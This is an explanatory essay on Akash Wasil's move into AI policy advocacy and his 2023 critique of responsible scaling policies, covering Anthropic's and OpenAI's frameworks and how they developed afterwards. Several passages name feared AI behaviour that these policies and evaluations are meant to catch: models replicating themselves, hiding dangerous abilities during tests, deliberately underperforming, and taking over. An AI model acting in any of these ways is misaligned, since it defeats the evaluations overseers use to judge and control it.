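# Akash Wasil's move from AI safety field-building to policy advocacy, and his criticism of responsible scaling policies

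## From building the AI safety community to meeting congressional staff, 2022–2023

Akash Wasil works on AI governance, meaning the laws, institutions and company rules that shape how people develop and use artificial intelligence. He was a doctoral student in clinical psychology at the University of Pennsylvania and was active in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited time and money. Most of his public writing is on two discussion sites, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, where he has posted as "Akash".

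In 2022 Wasil worked mainly on field-building for AI safety, which is the research and policy meant to keep advanced AI from causing catastrophes, including human extinction. Field-building, or community building, means recruiting, advising and connecting people so that more of them work on a problem. In 2023 he turned to policy advocacy. He met congressional staff in Washington and began to object to the "responsible scaling policies" that AI companies were adopting. He later co-wrote a draft treaty to limit the computing power used in training AI. The change was gradual and began with an argument about how AI safety researchers should spend their time.

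### The field-builder's advice

In spring 2022 Wasil went to three effective altruism conferences, in Oxford, Boston and London, and had 101 one-to-one conversations, give or take ten. Most were with people interested in AI safety or in building the community around it. His report on them, *Three Reflections from 101 EA Global Conversations* (2022), gives a fair picture of a field-builder's daily work.

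Wasil had recently moved to Berkeley, where many AI safety researchers lived and worked, and he found that people elsewhere often did not know what was going on there, including some who had already put more than a hundred hours into AI safety work. He illustrated the problem with an invented student, Alice, who plans a summer of machine learning research with little bearing on safety. He would ask whether she had considered a particular open problem in alignment (the technical work of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend), or a grant to study on her own and visit Berkeley. He wanted her to know these options existed, but he did not tell her to drop her plans. After such talks, he would often add the person to group chats with others who could help.

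He also advised people to consider wilder possibilities and to write their plans down. He thought a student organiser who planned to stay at his own university should spend ten minutes to an hour seriously considering alternatives, such as starting a group in India or running a global research competition. At least ten times, someone described a plan to him in detail and then admitted to having written none of it down. A commenter from the careers charity 80,000 Hours said the three points were a pretty good summary of what its one-on-one advisers try to do.

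The options Wasil suggested did not include government work. He did pass on a warning that mass outreach can damage the quality of a community's thinking, which critics soon used against him.

### The argument for buying time

On 5 November 2022 Wasil, Thomas Larsen and Olivia Jimenez published *Instead of technical research, more people should focus on buying time*. Wasil's account is named Orpheus16 on GreaterWrong (2022), a mirror of LessWrong. They used "buying time" to mean work meant to delay dangerous AI so that safety research has longer to succeed. They estimated that about 80% of alignment researchers were working directly on alignment and thought about 50% should be, with the other half buying time. They also thought about 90% of competent community builders were doing typical community building, and that 70% would be better. If there were 300 technical safety researchers, a common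 estimate, the first change alone would have moved about 90 people.

The case for buying time rested on the fact that a year's delay gives every alignment researcher an extra year. Emrik, a commenter on the EA Forum, expressed this as a formula. Suppose an average researcher does x units of work a year and has n years left before transformative AI arrives. Staying in research yields x × n units. If the same person instead delays the arrival by m years, and p people are doing research, the delay yields x × m × p units. Buying time produces more work whenever m × p is greater than n.

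With 300 researchers, someone choosing between a year of research and a year of work on delay would need to delay dangerous AI by more than 1/300 of a year, about 1.2 days, for delay to be the better choice. A researcher five times as productive as the average would need about six days. The threshold is lower if the field is growing, because more people will be there to use the extra time. Emrik's formula assumes that research and delay do not affect each other, though he expected each to help the other somewhat in practice. The figure of 300 was rough, but *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment*, another essay on the forum, also treats it as plausible.

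Linch, another commenter, doubted that one person could delay AI by even a day or so. Linch estimated that perhaps 300 people worked on alignment and 30,000 on making AI more capable. Naively, that made buying time a hundred times less efficient, so a person would need to be a hundred times better at it than at research. Emrik replied that the number of people pushing AI forward hurts both activities equally and so cancels out. Linch disagreed, arguing that AI companies would gladly adopt safety techniques if they were cheap, whereas asking people to hold off on building AI goes against their interests and gets harder as more people have a stake.

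The two positions are more compatible than the exchange suggests, because Emrik was describing how much a delay is worth and Linch how much effort it takes. If progress in AI simply tracked the number of people working on it, removing one of 30,000 workers for a year would delay it by about 17 minutes, and a delay of 1.2 days would require a hundred such removals, which is Linch's factor of a hundred. The case for buying time therefore depends on influence being very unevenly spread, so that persuading a few people at a few companies has a much larger effect than their share of the workforce would suggest.

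Wasil and his co-authors assumed this. They expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI able to do most of what people can do, within five to fifteen years. In a follow-up, *Ways to buy time* (2022), they wrote that AGI timelines depended largely on the culture of the major AI labs: how worried leaders and researchers were, whether they had concrete steps to take, and how burdensome those steps were. Their three favourite interventions were direct conversations with researchers at the labs, demonstrations of alignment failures in existing models, and events that brought lab staff and safety researchers together. They also praised a project led by Beth Barnes to build evaluations, or "evals", that would reveal when a model was dangerous and might lead a lab to delay its release.

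The multiplier also applies to harm, so a clumsy effort that brings dangerous AI forward by 1.2 days cancels out a year of average research. Several critics thought efforts were likely to be clumsy. Max Clarke argued that failed outreach could damage relations with mainstream machine learning researchers and prevent later cooperation, while a failed research project usually does no harm. RobertM replied that research carried risks too, because work meant to help alignment had often advanced AI's capabilities.

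Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, made the most searching criticism. He thought buying time was among the best things he could do himself, but the idea of a 10,000-person community attempting it terrified him. He wrote that outreach to machine learning researchers had tended to reshape the arguments to fit a machine learning paper, and had left people confused about what makes AI safe. *Ways to buy time* quotes him at length and agrees with many of his concerns. It warns that the work requires strong models of what could go wrong, and asks readers to contact its authors before trying anything risky. These precautions were sensible, but they fit poorly with a proposal to move 30% of a field.

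Jan Kulveit, an alignment researcher, said the post read to him like AI governance and AI strategy "reinvented under a different name", with little sign that its authors had talked to the people already working on them. He added that anyone the post could persuade to switch was probably a poor fit for the work. Other commenters were gentler. One said the area was so unsettled that newcomers could contribute without reading everything, and another suggested about ten hours of reading and ten of conversation as reasonable preparation.

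Nearly all the interventions on the list were aimed at AI labs and their researchers, which supports Kulveit's point. One commenter worried that people would overlook government altogether because they had learned about it mainly from the news. The commenter pointed out that the United States government has about $1.5 trillion a year in discretionary spending and has the leading AI companies in its jurisdiction. Wasil was in Washington within six months.

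### Congress, May and June 2023

In March 2023 Wasil began working on governance projects at the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a nonprofit. One was a response to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, a federal agency that had requested public comments on AI accountability. He started to sketch a licensing system for the most advanced AI models and wondered what policymakers would think of it. He described this that December in *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk* (2023), a dialogue with the LessWrong user hath.

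He first consulted between ten and twenty people in AI governance. The vast majority had never spoken to a congressional staffer, and none of the few who had done so had raised AI risk. Most told him the idea seemed important and neglected but confusing. Several encouraged him, but one fairly prominent person told him outright not to go. CAIS approved the trip, though Wasil was clear that the idea was his. This consultation partly addresses Kulveit's complaint of the previous autumn, but rumours still spread that Wasil had acted on his own.

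He prepared by reading books about Congress, rehearsing with policymakers he knew and starting with low-stakes meetings. He got 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff, mainly by sending a short mass email to technology policy staffers. Most were with legislative assistants and legislative correspondents, who hold mid-level and junior positions, and a few were with legislative directors. He would introduce CAIS, say he was concerned about global security risks from advanced AI, outline his ideas on regulation and then take questions. Staffers asked about extinction, deepfakes and how to regulate without losing to China.

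He had expected people to dismiss extinction as science fiction, but found busy generalists desperate for someone to explain what a large language model was. Many seemed truly worried about extinction but had no intention of working on it, which reminded him how unusual it is to decide to change jobs after hearing of such a risk. About 10% of offices said their member was very interested and was thinking of introducing a bill or playing a central part in someone else's. He counted about four staffers, three Democrats and one Republican, who both cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to move legislation. That was roughly one for every fifteen meetings, and he thought finding them was most of the trip's value.

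These are Wasil's own impressions, and he acknowledged that they were weak evidence, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and will not say that a meeting wasted their time. What people did afterwards was firmer evidence. Some sent him drafts their offices were working on, some introduced him to colleagues, and he met two members of Congress this way.

A commenter who had tried AI policy work in Washington in 2018 thought it a serious omission that Wasil's account never mentioned committees or their chairs. The commenter argued that a fifth of the members hold more than four fifths of the power, and that the least powerful half are the easiest to see and have staff whose job is to make visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that committees matter a great deal, especially for anyone with a specific bill. He explained that a bill normally has to get through committee before the full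 chamber can vote on it, that the chair largely decides what the committee discusses, and that a bill also needs a member willing to champion it. No committee was devoted to AI, so advocates had to guess which one would receive a given bill, though he thought they could narrow the likely ones to between one and three in each chamber. He did not say how many of the members whose offices he had visited sat on those committees, so it is hard to judge the value of his 50 to 70 meetings.

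His list of things to do differently was mostly practical. He would have brought draft legislation, because staffers kept asking for it and took people who had it more seriously. He would have cut the response to the agency, which was more than twenty pages long, and carried a printed one-page summary from the start. He would also have brought business cards, which people in Washington seem to like. To head off the rumours, he would have circulated a document setting out his reasoning, the people he had consulted and the risks he saw. And he would have said more about humans losing control of AI, which he had usually mentioned only as part of a longer list of dangers.

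Helping to draft the CAIS statement on AI risk may have taken Wasil far less effort than his other work that spring and had more effect. The statement, a single sentence signed by many leading AI researchers and executives, ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. The text was finished before he left for Washington, and he cited it in his meetings after its release. He had been doubtful about another open letter, but later guessed that contributing to one good sentence had mattered over a hundred times more than many other things he did.

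Wasil came away believing that Congress was unusually open to new ideas about AI, but that it was very hard to get Congress to do anything. Events in 2026 supported both beliefs. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), an article on Representative Min's website, reports that members of both parties voiced their anxieties at a House subcommittee roundtable on AI in April, and that the discussion turned existential. In August a group of House members asked the Speaker for immediate public hearings with the heads of the largest AI companies, in a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar (2026). They wrote that Congress "has so far completely failed to respond" to the threats from AI, in a passage quoted by MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. Two Democrats led the letter and addressed it to a Republican, so some of the criticism is partisan. Still, three years after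 Wasil's trip, members were asking for hearings, an early step in making a law.

### Research or advocacy

Beneath the dialogue, Wasil wrote that most people in AI governance did research and rarely dealt with policymakers. Even after GPT-4's release in March 2023 had made the subject respectable, he thought the community was probably doing too much research and too little outreach. He also found the established AI safety people in Washington too dismissive of newcomers. He wrote that their fear of socially inept or politically naive arrivals was reasonable, but that the resulting culture discouraged him and his peers from saying plainly what they believed.

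Not everyone in the comments accepted the diagnosis. One replied that until recently governance people had had very few requests to put to a government, and knew of someone who had been gaining influence inside government and quit for that very reason. On this view research was the bottleneck. Another took Wasil's side and said the whole appeal of governance was that it needed execution more than study. (How concrete a proposal has to be before anyone campaigns for it became a dispute of its own.)

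Wasil had already acted on his view by helping Larsen set up the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group that planned to tell policymakers openly that extinction risk was the reason for its proposals. Larsen was its first chief executive. Wasil helped draft legislation, introduced Larsen to the sympathetic staffers he had met, and recommended the group to donors, disclosing that Larsen was a friend.

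In 2025 Jason Green-Lowe, by then the Center's executive director, announced that the traditional donors had declined to fund it and that it would have to shut down unless money arrived within 30 days. The Center closed, and a post-mortem partly blamed the Center itself, including its hiring mistakes, and partly blamed funders who favoured research and set the bar for advocacy too high.

Green-Lowe also tried to measure the imbalance. From public websites and LinkedIn profiles, he counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time AI governance researchers in the United States and 55.75 advocates, or about 3.6 to one. The ratio was still almost three to one when he assumed that every researcher spent a tenth of the week on advocacy, half as effectively as a professional advocate. He left out the ten people at his own organisation because they were about to lose their jobs; including them would have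 lowered the first ratio to about 3.1 to one. The count has obvious weaknesses. He was raising money for advocacy at the time, he sorted people by job title and what he called snap judgment, and he did not publish the list.

Two years on, researchers still far outnumbered advocates, as Wasil had described, but the ratio alone is not enough to judge whether that was a mistake. Green-Lowe argued that it was, comparing researchers to surveyors and advocates to carpenters. A surveyor is useful on a site with a thousand carpenters but wasted on a site with one. The comparison holds if research does good only by equipping advocates, but researchers also advise AI companies on their safety practices. Green-Lowe's stories from Capitol Hill are harder to dismiss. In December 2024 he met at least five offices that were surprised to learn that existing whistleblower laws did not cover AI developers,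 and in 2025 a district office director asked him for material explaining what a data centre is. Those gaps could be filled without further research, but somebody had to go and talk to people, as Wasil had said in 2023.

The Center's closure is more ambiguous. It may show the neglect of advocacy that Wasil complained of, or that donors were unimpressed by this one group's results.

In 2022 Wasil and his co-authors urged people to support the safety and governance teams at the major AI labs and to consider joining them. By April 2024, after several departures from OpenAI, he was writing that people at the labs should seriously consider quitting for government and policy work. He wanted everyone on a lab governance team, and many technical researchers, to spend at least two hours thinking and writing about their alternatives. He argued that competitive pressure was overwhelming good intentions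 inside the companies, while governments were still unsure what to do and could use people who understood the dangers.

One reader feared that the companies would have almost nobody left who was serious about safety. Wasil accepted that this would be a real problem if very many people quit, and thought the recent departures had strengthened the case for staying at OpenAI in particular. But he did not expect that many to leave. The labs paid better, moved faster and were more fun to work at than a government department, and he thought this would keep more safety-minded people there than was ideal.

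## The 2023 case against "responsible scaling policies", and the replies

In October 2023 Wasil wrote two long comments criticising the idea of responsible scaling policies (RSPs) and, even more, the way their supporters presented it. An RSP is a company's voluntary policy that ties further training or release of AI models to tests for dangerous capabilities and to matching safeguards. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had published the first one that September. Wasil was arguing in public with some of the people who had written and promoted these policies, six months before he advised people at the labs to think about leaving. The argument was about version 1.0 of Anthropic's policy. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July 2026.

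### How the first policy worked

Anthropic (2023) aimed the policy at catastrophes directly caused by an AI model, on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. It sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), loosely based on the US government's biosafety levels for handling dangerous biological materials. ASL-1 covers models that obviously pose no such risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covers models with early signs of dangerous abilities that are not yet reliable enough to matter, and Anthropic put Claude 2, its model at the time, at this level.

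A model reached ASL-3 if it substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse above what search engines and textbooks already allow, or if it showed early signs of replicating itself without human help. Either ability counted whether the model had it immediately or only after further training that cost less than 1% of the original. Anthropic's first concern about misuse was biological weapons. It defined early signs of self-replication as a 50% success rate on a set list of tasks.

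Anthropic promised to run evals for these abilities every three months and after every fourfold increase in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power that training the model would have taken without any improvement in training methods. It also aimed for a sixfold safety buffer, so that the evals would flag a model at about a sixth of the effective compute at which it became dangerous. A model just below the threshold for being flagged would be tested again after a fourfold increase, when its effective compute would still have to grow by a factor of 1.5 to reach the dangerous level.

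If a model triggered the alarm, Anthropic had to pause training unless ASL-3 security was in place. That security had to make it unlikely that criminals or terrorists could steal the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and expensive for a state to steal them. Before anyone inside or outside the company could use the model, leading experts had to spend dozens of hours on each dangerous subject trying and failing to get seriously harmful help from it.

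Anthropic did not define ASL-4 but promised to do so before training any ASL-3 model. It compared this approach to building an aeroplane while flying it. It also said it might loosen its restrictions substantially, after consulting governments, if a "clearly bad actor", such as a rogue state, was scaling so recklessly that global catastrophe was imminent.

The general idea came from ARC Evals, a group that tests AI models and is now called METR. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a company to state which capabilities would make further scaling unsafe, what protections it needs, how it will catch warning signs, whether it is prepared to pause, and how outsiders can check on it. METR's exception for competitors was broader than Anthropic's. A company could keep scaling if it thought the risk from others' scaling was unacceptably high and it had exhausted other remedies,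 including lobbying for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and the government that its own scaling was no longer safe.

### Good policies and existing ones

Wasil's first comment answered *RSPs are pauses done right*, a post by Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who had helped draft the company's policy. Hubinger thought that campaigners for a pause in AI development lacked a concrete proposal. He argued that anyone who wanted a pause must have some condition in mind for ending it, and should press companies, and then governments, to write that condition into RSPs. Wasil called the post the clearest account so far of how RSPs were supposed to work. He then compared the RSP he would like to see with the existing ones.

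| What Wasil wanted | What he thought existed | Anthropic's version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Named tests for named dangerous capabilities | Unspecified evals | A task list for self-replication; bioweapons tests still in development |
| A stated response to a bad result, such as no scaling until the model passes a second test | "Trust us" | A pause in training until the next level's security is ready |
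| Named safeguards, with reasons to expect them to work | Promises of better security and good safety techniques | Detailed measures for ASL-3, none for ASL-4 |
| Evidence that the tests will exist in time, work and err on the side of caution | A very young science with no agreed way to read results | A sixfold buffer, and an admission that the field is "nascent" |
| A way to deal with rivals that ignore RSPs or publish weak ones | None without government, and permission to break promises if a rival might win | Looser rules only in an extreme emergency |

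The middle column is fair about ASL-4, the level at which Wasil expected the danger of an AI takeover to arise, but less fair about ASL-3. Wasil conflated METR's and Anthropic's clauses on competitors. Fear of losing a race is close to METR's clause, but Anthropic's required an imminent global catastrophe.

He made several concessions in the same comment. He thought many of the weaknesses came from the situation the companies were in. He thought it was "the right call" to admit that Anthropic would break its policy if a bad actor was about to cause a catastrophe, and that it was a good bet for some people to develop evals. He had heard others accuse RSP supporters of deliberately diluting the policy debate, but said he was not yet convinced.

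### Whether Anthropic had said when it would stop

Wasil's second comment was on *We're Not Ready*, a post by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky had spent several months helping to get RSPs adopted, and he disclosed that he was married to Anthropic's president. Wasil complained that Anthropic's policy did not make clear when the company would pause, for how long, or what safeguards would let it resume.

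A defender of the policy replied that Wasil had obviously not read it, and quoted Anthropic's promise to pause scaling or delay release whenever it could scale faster than it could follow the safety procedures. The accusation was unfair, because Wasil's comment mentioned both the fourfold testing interval and the security requirement, but the quotation showed that he had overstated his case.

Another commenter sided with Wasil, arguing that the security requirements were a checklist Anthropic could complete whenever it chose, and that they did not depend on how a model behaved. In the commenter's view, a real pause would mean that Anthropic wanted to continue but could not, and the checklist would never cause that. The defender agreed that this was a fairly weak commitment to pause, but pointed out that training had to stop if a model reached ASL-3 before the security was ready. The defender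 would have accepted the narrower criticism that Anthropic had not yet given any conditions for stopping apart from security.

That narrower criticism still holds. The checklist was a real condition, since a company in a hurry could fail to meet it, but time and money were enough to satisfy it. The harder requirement was to define ASL-4 and its warning signs before training an ASL-3 model. Anthropic expected this to be difficult, partly because a misaligned model might hide its abilities during a test, but Anthropic itself would decide whether its definition was good enough.

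*Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* (simeon_c, 2023) also criticised the policy as vague, but for another reason. It compared RSPs with practice in industries such as nuclear power, where a regulator sets a maximum probability for an accident and the operator has to show that its plant is below that limit. Anthropic had called it "unlikely" that an ASL-3 model could survive on its own in the outside world. simeon_c asked whether that meant one chance in ten, a hundred or a thousand, since the first two would be alarming. Without a number, nobody could tell afterwards whether a company had managed the risk badly or had been unlucky. This objection is stronger than Wasil's because it applies even to the parts of the policy that Anthropic had worked out in detail.

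The usual reply was that nobody could have done better. One commenter told Wasil that ARC Evals and Anthropic had not written his ideal policy because doing so was a hard open problem, and invited him to propose better commitments. Wasil agreed that it was hard and did not blame ARC Evals for failing to solve it. He guessed that with a week or two and a few advisers he could improve on Anthropic's commitments, because the bar was low, but he expected that his versions would cost the company more and that it might not accept them for that reason. A later commenter under ARC Evals' *Responsible Scaling Policies* lent support to the objector, writing that it had by then become clear that nobody knew how to write an RSP that was predictably neither far too aggressive nor very weak.

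Hubinger defended leaving ASL-4 undefined on similar grounds. For models capable of taking over, he wanted companies to prove that they understood a model well enough to know if something was wrong with it. There was no measure of that understanding that would be hard for a company to game, so a definition written in 2023 would have been a bad one. He thought it better to wait and say explicitly that the answer was missing.

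In the dialogue *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?*, Oliver Habryka and another LessWrong user described Anthropic's policy as an IOU on the most important questions. They gave about a 60% chance that Anthropic would produce ASL-4 evals and some specific safeguards within two years, if no model reached ASL-3 first.

Wasil replied that if nobody could write a good enough RSP, supporters of RSPs should stop promoting them to governments and instead tell governments plainly that the field did not know how to scale safely.

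### The burden of proof

Wasil also thought that RSPs started from the wrong default, a complaint he had first made that April in *Reframing the burden of proof* (2023). He wrote that some people working on evals presumed a model safe unless testers found something dangerous. He had heard people say that companies should be free to release any model in which ARC Evals could find no fault. He wanted developers to provide positive evidence of safety, and a government or government-approved body to review it.

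Wasil gave three reasons why AI companies should have to prove their models safe. The possible loss, humanity's permanent destruction or disempowerment, far outweighed the benefit of having safe AI some years or decades sooner. Tests might miss dangers, especially in a model with an incentive to hide them. And the companies had more money, expertise and access to models than any independent auditor. His example was the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which makes drug companies run trials and wait for approval. He did not claim that the United States would probably set up such a system for AI, but he thought it was too early to settle for less.

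One reader of *Reframing the burden of proof* raised a difficulty that Wasil never fully resolved. The reader wrote that nobody knew what a proof of safety would look like, so the rule would ban all AI development if taken literally, and if taken loosely might produce a six-thousand-page filing that only large companies could afford to prepare. Wasil answered that requiring developers to show safety beyond a reasonable doubt was quite different from a ban. Another reader agreed with him but preferred the term "burden of evidence".

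Wasil's standard was closer to a ban than he suggested. A footnote to his April post gives a full or almost full understanding of a model's decision-making as an example of sufficient evidence. He admitted that researchers had no concrete answers yet and wrote that until companies could prove safety, "we should err on the side of caution". Strictly applied, that standard would have stopped development of the most advanced models of 2023 for some time.

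Karnofsky made the same point in a late reply to the second comment, asking how heavy a burden Wasil had in mind. He argued that nobody knew how to rule out every route to disaster, including the chance that thieves might steal a model and later find ways to make it more dangerous, so requiring companies to do this amounted to an immediate pause. He added that a lighter burden might be compatible with the work already under way on RSPs.

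A commenter also replied that a good RSP does put the burden on the company, which would have to make a high-quality argument that each risky step was safe before taking it. Anthropic's argument in 2023 was that tests showed its model was ASL-2, with no sign of ASL-3. The commenter expected this argument to fail eventually, perhaps because a model learned to underperform on purpose, but estimated the overall risk at below 1% as long as the argument held.

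The reply is right that RSPs made companies do the testing, but that answers only part of the April complaint. Under version 1.0, Anthropic carried on training if the tests found nothing, so a weak test favoured the company. Anthropic wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was "generally not possible today". Wasil was right that training continued by default, but he had not shown that a government could reverse this default without halting frontier development. *Affirmative safety* (2024) returned to the principle that developers must show their activities are safe, drawing on established practice in other high-risk industries.

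### The name and the publicity

The publicity around RSPs disappointed Wasil most. He expected it to give policymakers a higher opinion of RSPs than the policies deserved, and he thought the RSP posts would have most of their effect, good or bad, by influencing policy. He also said the discussion followed a motte-and-bailey pattern, in which people promote a bold claim and retreat to a modest one when challenged. He wrote that the policies' name "sounds like it came out of a propaganda department".

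That same month, simeon_c, not Wasil, wrote more harshly that the name was "heavily misleading policymakers" if models at ASL-3 carried a 1% risk of catastrophe while RSPs gave the impression of covering it. The 1% figure came from AI risk experts whom simeon_c had consulted informally. *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* thanks Wasil, among others, for feedback and adds that their help does not mean they endorse it.

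Both critics wanted a new name, and simeon_c suggested "Voluntary Safety Commitments". In the dialogue, Habryka objected that "responsible scaling" presupposed that a company could scale responsibly and would keep scaling. The other speaker agreed that the term was bad but did not agree that it mattered much. The dialogue proposed "Conditional Pause Commitments", and *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*, another post in the debate, also accepted that name as an alternative. OpenAI was already planning a "Risk-Informed Development Policy", on the grounds that capabilities can jump without much increase in scale. Karnofsky leaned towards agreeing that another name would be better, but doubted that the name still mattered once companies were choosing their own.

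Several supporters answered the criticism of how RSPs were publicised by saying they had never meant the policies to be enough. Hubinger wrote that he was happy to see people push for stronger measures and did not think RSPs were all that was needed. Paul Christiano, who supplied much of the thinking behind RSPs, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that good RSPs could reduce risk dramatically but that voluntary adoption was no substitute for regulation. Karnofsky went further, writing that the world would pause now if everyone shared his views, and that regulation should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves. Wasil praised him for saying so and said he would have criticised ARC Evals and Anthropic less if they had been as clear. simeon_c asked Karnofsky to put something similar at the top of the ARC Evals post.

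ARC Evals changed its post, and the changes are good evidence for Wasil's complaint. It had originally introduced RSPs as "one of the most promising paths forward" and as a pragmatic middle ground between people who wanted moratoriums and people who thought it too early to worry. On 26 October 2023 it replaced the "middle ground" heading with "Broad appeal". It added that voluntary commitments would be insufficient, that it had not designed RSPs for policymakers, and that it did not intend them to replace regulation. In a footnote, it explained that readers had worried about that misunderstanding. Anthropic had announced its own policy hoping it would provide "useful inspiration to policymakers".

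Wasil overreached on one detail when he accused ARC Evals, in the EA Forum copy of his first comment, of explicitly painting supporters of a moratorium as "extreme". ARC Evals had used the word "extremely" to describe the danger those people saw in AI. In the LessWrong version, Wasil made the milder charge that ARC Evals had placed them at one end of a spectrum. His main point holds, and Karnofsky accepted that early communications could have emphasized the need for regulation more. However, neither side showed that any particular official had been misled.

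### Whether a weak measure does harm

Wasil's most ambitious claim was that an improvement can leave the world worse off, either by entrenching the wrong way of thinking or by using up a short period of political attention that could have produced something stronger. His example was the British government, which was about to host an AI safety summit and wanted something substantial to show for it. He feared that if companies gave ministers a weak policy to point to, the ministers might stop there. He also argued that the odds of a moratorium or a licensing system depended partly on what respected groups said about them, so calling such measures unrealistic made them less likely.

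Karnofsky had written in his post that fighting improvements because people might mistake them for sufficient progress felt "icky" to him. In his reply, he granted that such improvements could do harm in principle, but he preferred to accept them, call them insufficient, and trust in winning the argument for doing more. He thought it was easier to build coalitions around whether a proposal beat the status quo than around whether it beat the best alternative that might have been possible. He also believed that some progress usually made further progress easier.

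Hubinger defended the same belief with an analogy to American politics, where presidents who get bills through Congress tend to gain influence and pass more. He added that regulation had often begun with voluntary commitments, because a government can easily see what to do when all but a few companies have adopted a standard. Posting as evhub, he told simeon_c that this was their real disagreement, since he agreed that existing RSPs were insufficient. He expected new opportunities for legislation to keep arising quickly as AI grew in economic importance. simeon_c feared that serious risks would arrive before governments had time to correct a bad first law.

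Wasil's claim that RSPs could displace stronger laws is plausible, but in October 2023 he had no example of this happening. Hubinger's evidence was also indirect, since a president's standing with Congress is quite different from an AI company's standing with a regulator. Their disagreement was largely about how often political attention would return.

Wasil also thought that too much of the AI safety community's best talent had gone into RSPs and the labs, and that more people should work for groups such as the Center for AI Policy that campaigned for stronger measures. He asked everyone working on RSPs to spend at least a few hours considering this, though he expected that some would reasonably decide to stay. Karnofsky replied that only a handful of people had been working out the conditions for a pause when Wasil wrote, and that most of them would otherwise have been doing evals or other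 work rather than campaigning for an immediate pause.

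## How company safety policies developed after the criticism

Wasil discussed company policies several more times in the first half of 2024, starting with one he preferred to Anthropic's. The companies have since rewritten their policies, and three governments have written laws or codes about them. Most of his October 2023 claims can now be compared with what has happened since.

### OpenAI's framework

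In December 2023, OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework, a policy much like Anthropic's. Wasil reviewed it the next month in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* (2024). He thought the name was excellent because it led readers to ask what they should be prepared for and did not imply that anyone could scale responsibly. He was about 80% confident that policymakers and other non-experts would find the document much clearer than Anthropic's. He suggested testing this by giving policymakers an hour with each document and asking them to summarise its concrete points.

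Under its framework, OpenAI rated its models low, medium, high or critical in each of several categories of risk. It would not release a model rated high, or keep developing one rated critical, until safeguards had lowered the rating. Wasil's main criticism was that OpenAI had not said which safeguards would be enough. The framework allowed it either to train a dangerous model until testers could no longer get a weapon design out of it, or to stop until researchers understood how the model worked. He also worried that OpenAI could still use a high-risk model internally, even one able to do new machine learning research, which could set off a runaway acceleration of AI progress.

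He took two of his recommendations, safety levels tied to a model's general ability and a promise to protect model weights from theft, from Anthropic's policy. He also wanted two of OpenAI's safety officials to have a veto over development and release. A commenter warned that a veto would change whom the company appointed, and that a perceptive adviser who had to persuade people might be more useful than an unperceptive official with a veto.

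OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in 2025. High ratings now trigger security controls, as Wasil had wanted, but AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* found that OpenAI had still not specified its response to critical ratings. For models that could speed up AI research, a high rating triggered only security controls, so the new framework largely did not address his worry about internal use.

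Other companies also avoided Anthropic's name. Google DeepMind chose "Frontier Safety Framework" and Meta chose "Frontier AI Framework". *Scaling AI Safely*, from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, used "Preparedness Framework" for the whole class of policies and judged them net-positive. Wasil was evidently not alone in disliking the term "responsible scaling", though none of this shows that the name changed any official's mind.

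His position also seems less absolute in his review than it had in October. He still thought voluntary commitments were insufficient, but he wrote that companies' efforts could give governments "helpful inspiration", which is almost exactly what Anthropic had hoped its own policy would do.

### Criticism of the labs

In May 2024 Wasil argued that too few people criticised the AI labs in public. He said many people in AI safety hoped to work at a lab and expected that criticising the labs would rule them out. The labs and a large funder, whose strategy he thought suited the labs, controlled most of the field's money. Groups that did speak out got a reputation for being untrustworthy, sometimes for good reasons that others then exaggerated. He had found it easier to criticise the labs after spending time in London and Washington.

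The person behind AI Lab Watch, which scores companies on safety, replied that senior people in the field had been overwhelmingly positive about the project. This person accepted that others often kept quiet for fear of harming themselves or their organisations, but recommended "evaluation" over criticism, saying that criticism is only useful when it is accurate. Wasil answered that a detailed scorecard threatened the labs less than a challenge to the whole idea of RSPs did.

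In June, Wasil complained about Anthropic's policy communications and its membership in an industry group that opposed SB 1047, a California bill to regulate the largest AI models. Trade group membership is weak evidence of a company's own position. In August, Anthropic told the governor that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

By late 2026, criticism was no longer scarce. *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a statement against Anthropic's risk-taking that appeared the day before the company's stock market launch and drew more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. The Center for AI Safety, where Wasil had worked in 2023, led the statement. Wasil's argument centred on whether people who want jobs at the labs feel free to speak, and the number of signatures does not show whether they now do.

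### Whether Anthropic's commitments became firmer

Anthropic revised its policy eight times between October 2024 and July 2026. The changelog in *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) covers all eight revisions, six of which are relevant to the 2023 argument.

| Version | Date | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Dropped the sixfold safety buffer; moved regular testing from every three months to every six; required a positive case that a model was far enough below the danger thresholds |
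| 2.1 | March 2025 | Dropped the promise to define the next level's tests in advance |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excluded all sophisticated insiders from the thieves that ASL-3 security must stop |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | Ended the general commitment to pause; added Risk Reports and public safety goals |
| 3.1 | April 2026 | Made explicit that Anthropic may pause even when the policy does not require it |
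| 3.4 | July 2026 | Revised the threshold for AI that automates AI research; limited guaranteed access to fully unredacted Risk Reports to at least 200 employees |

Version 2.0 partly supported Wasil's criticism. He had called the science of evals very young, and Anthropic now said it was not mature enough to determine how large a buffer should be. Anthropic also admitted to small breaches of version 1.0. It had finished one round of tests three days late and had run some tests without basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. The new requirement for a positive case moved the burden of proof towards the developer, as Wasil had wanted, although Anthropic still assessed that case itself.

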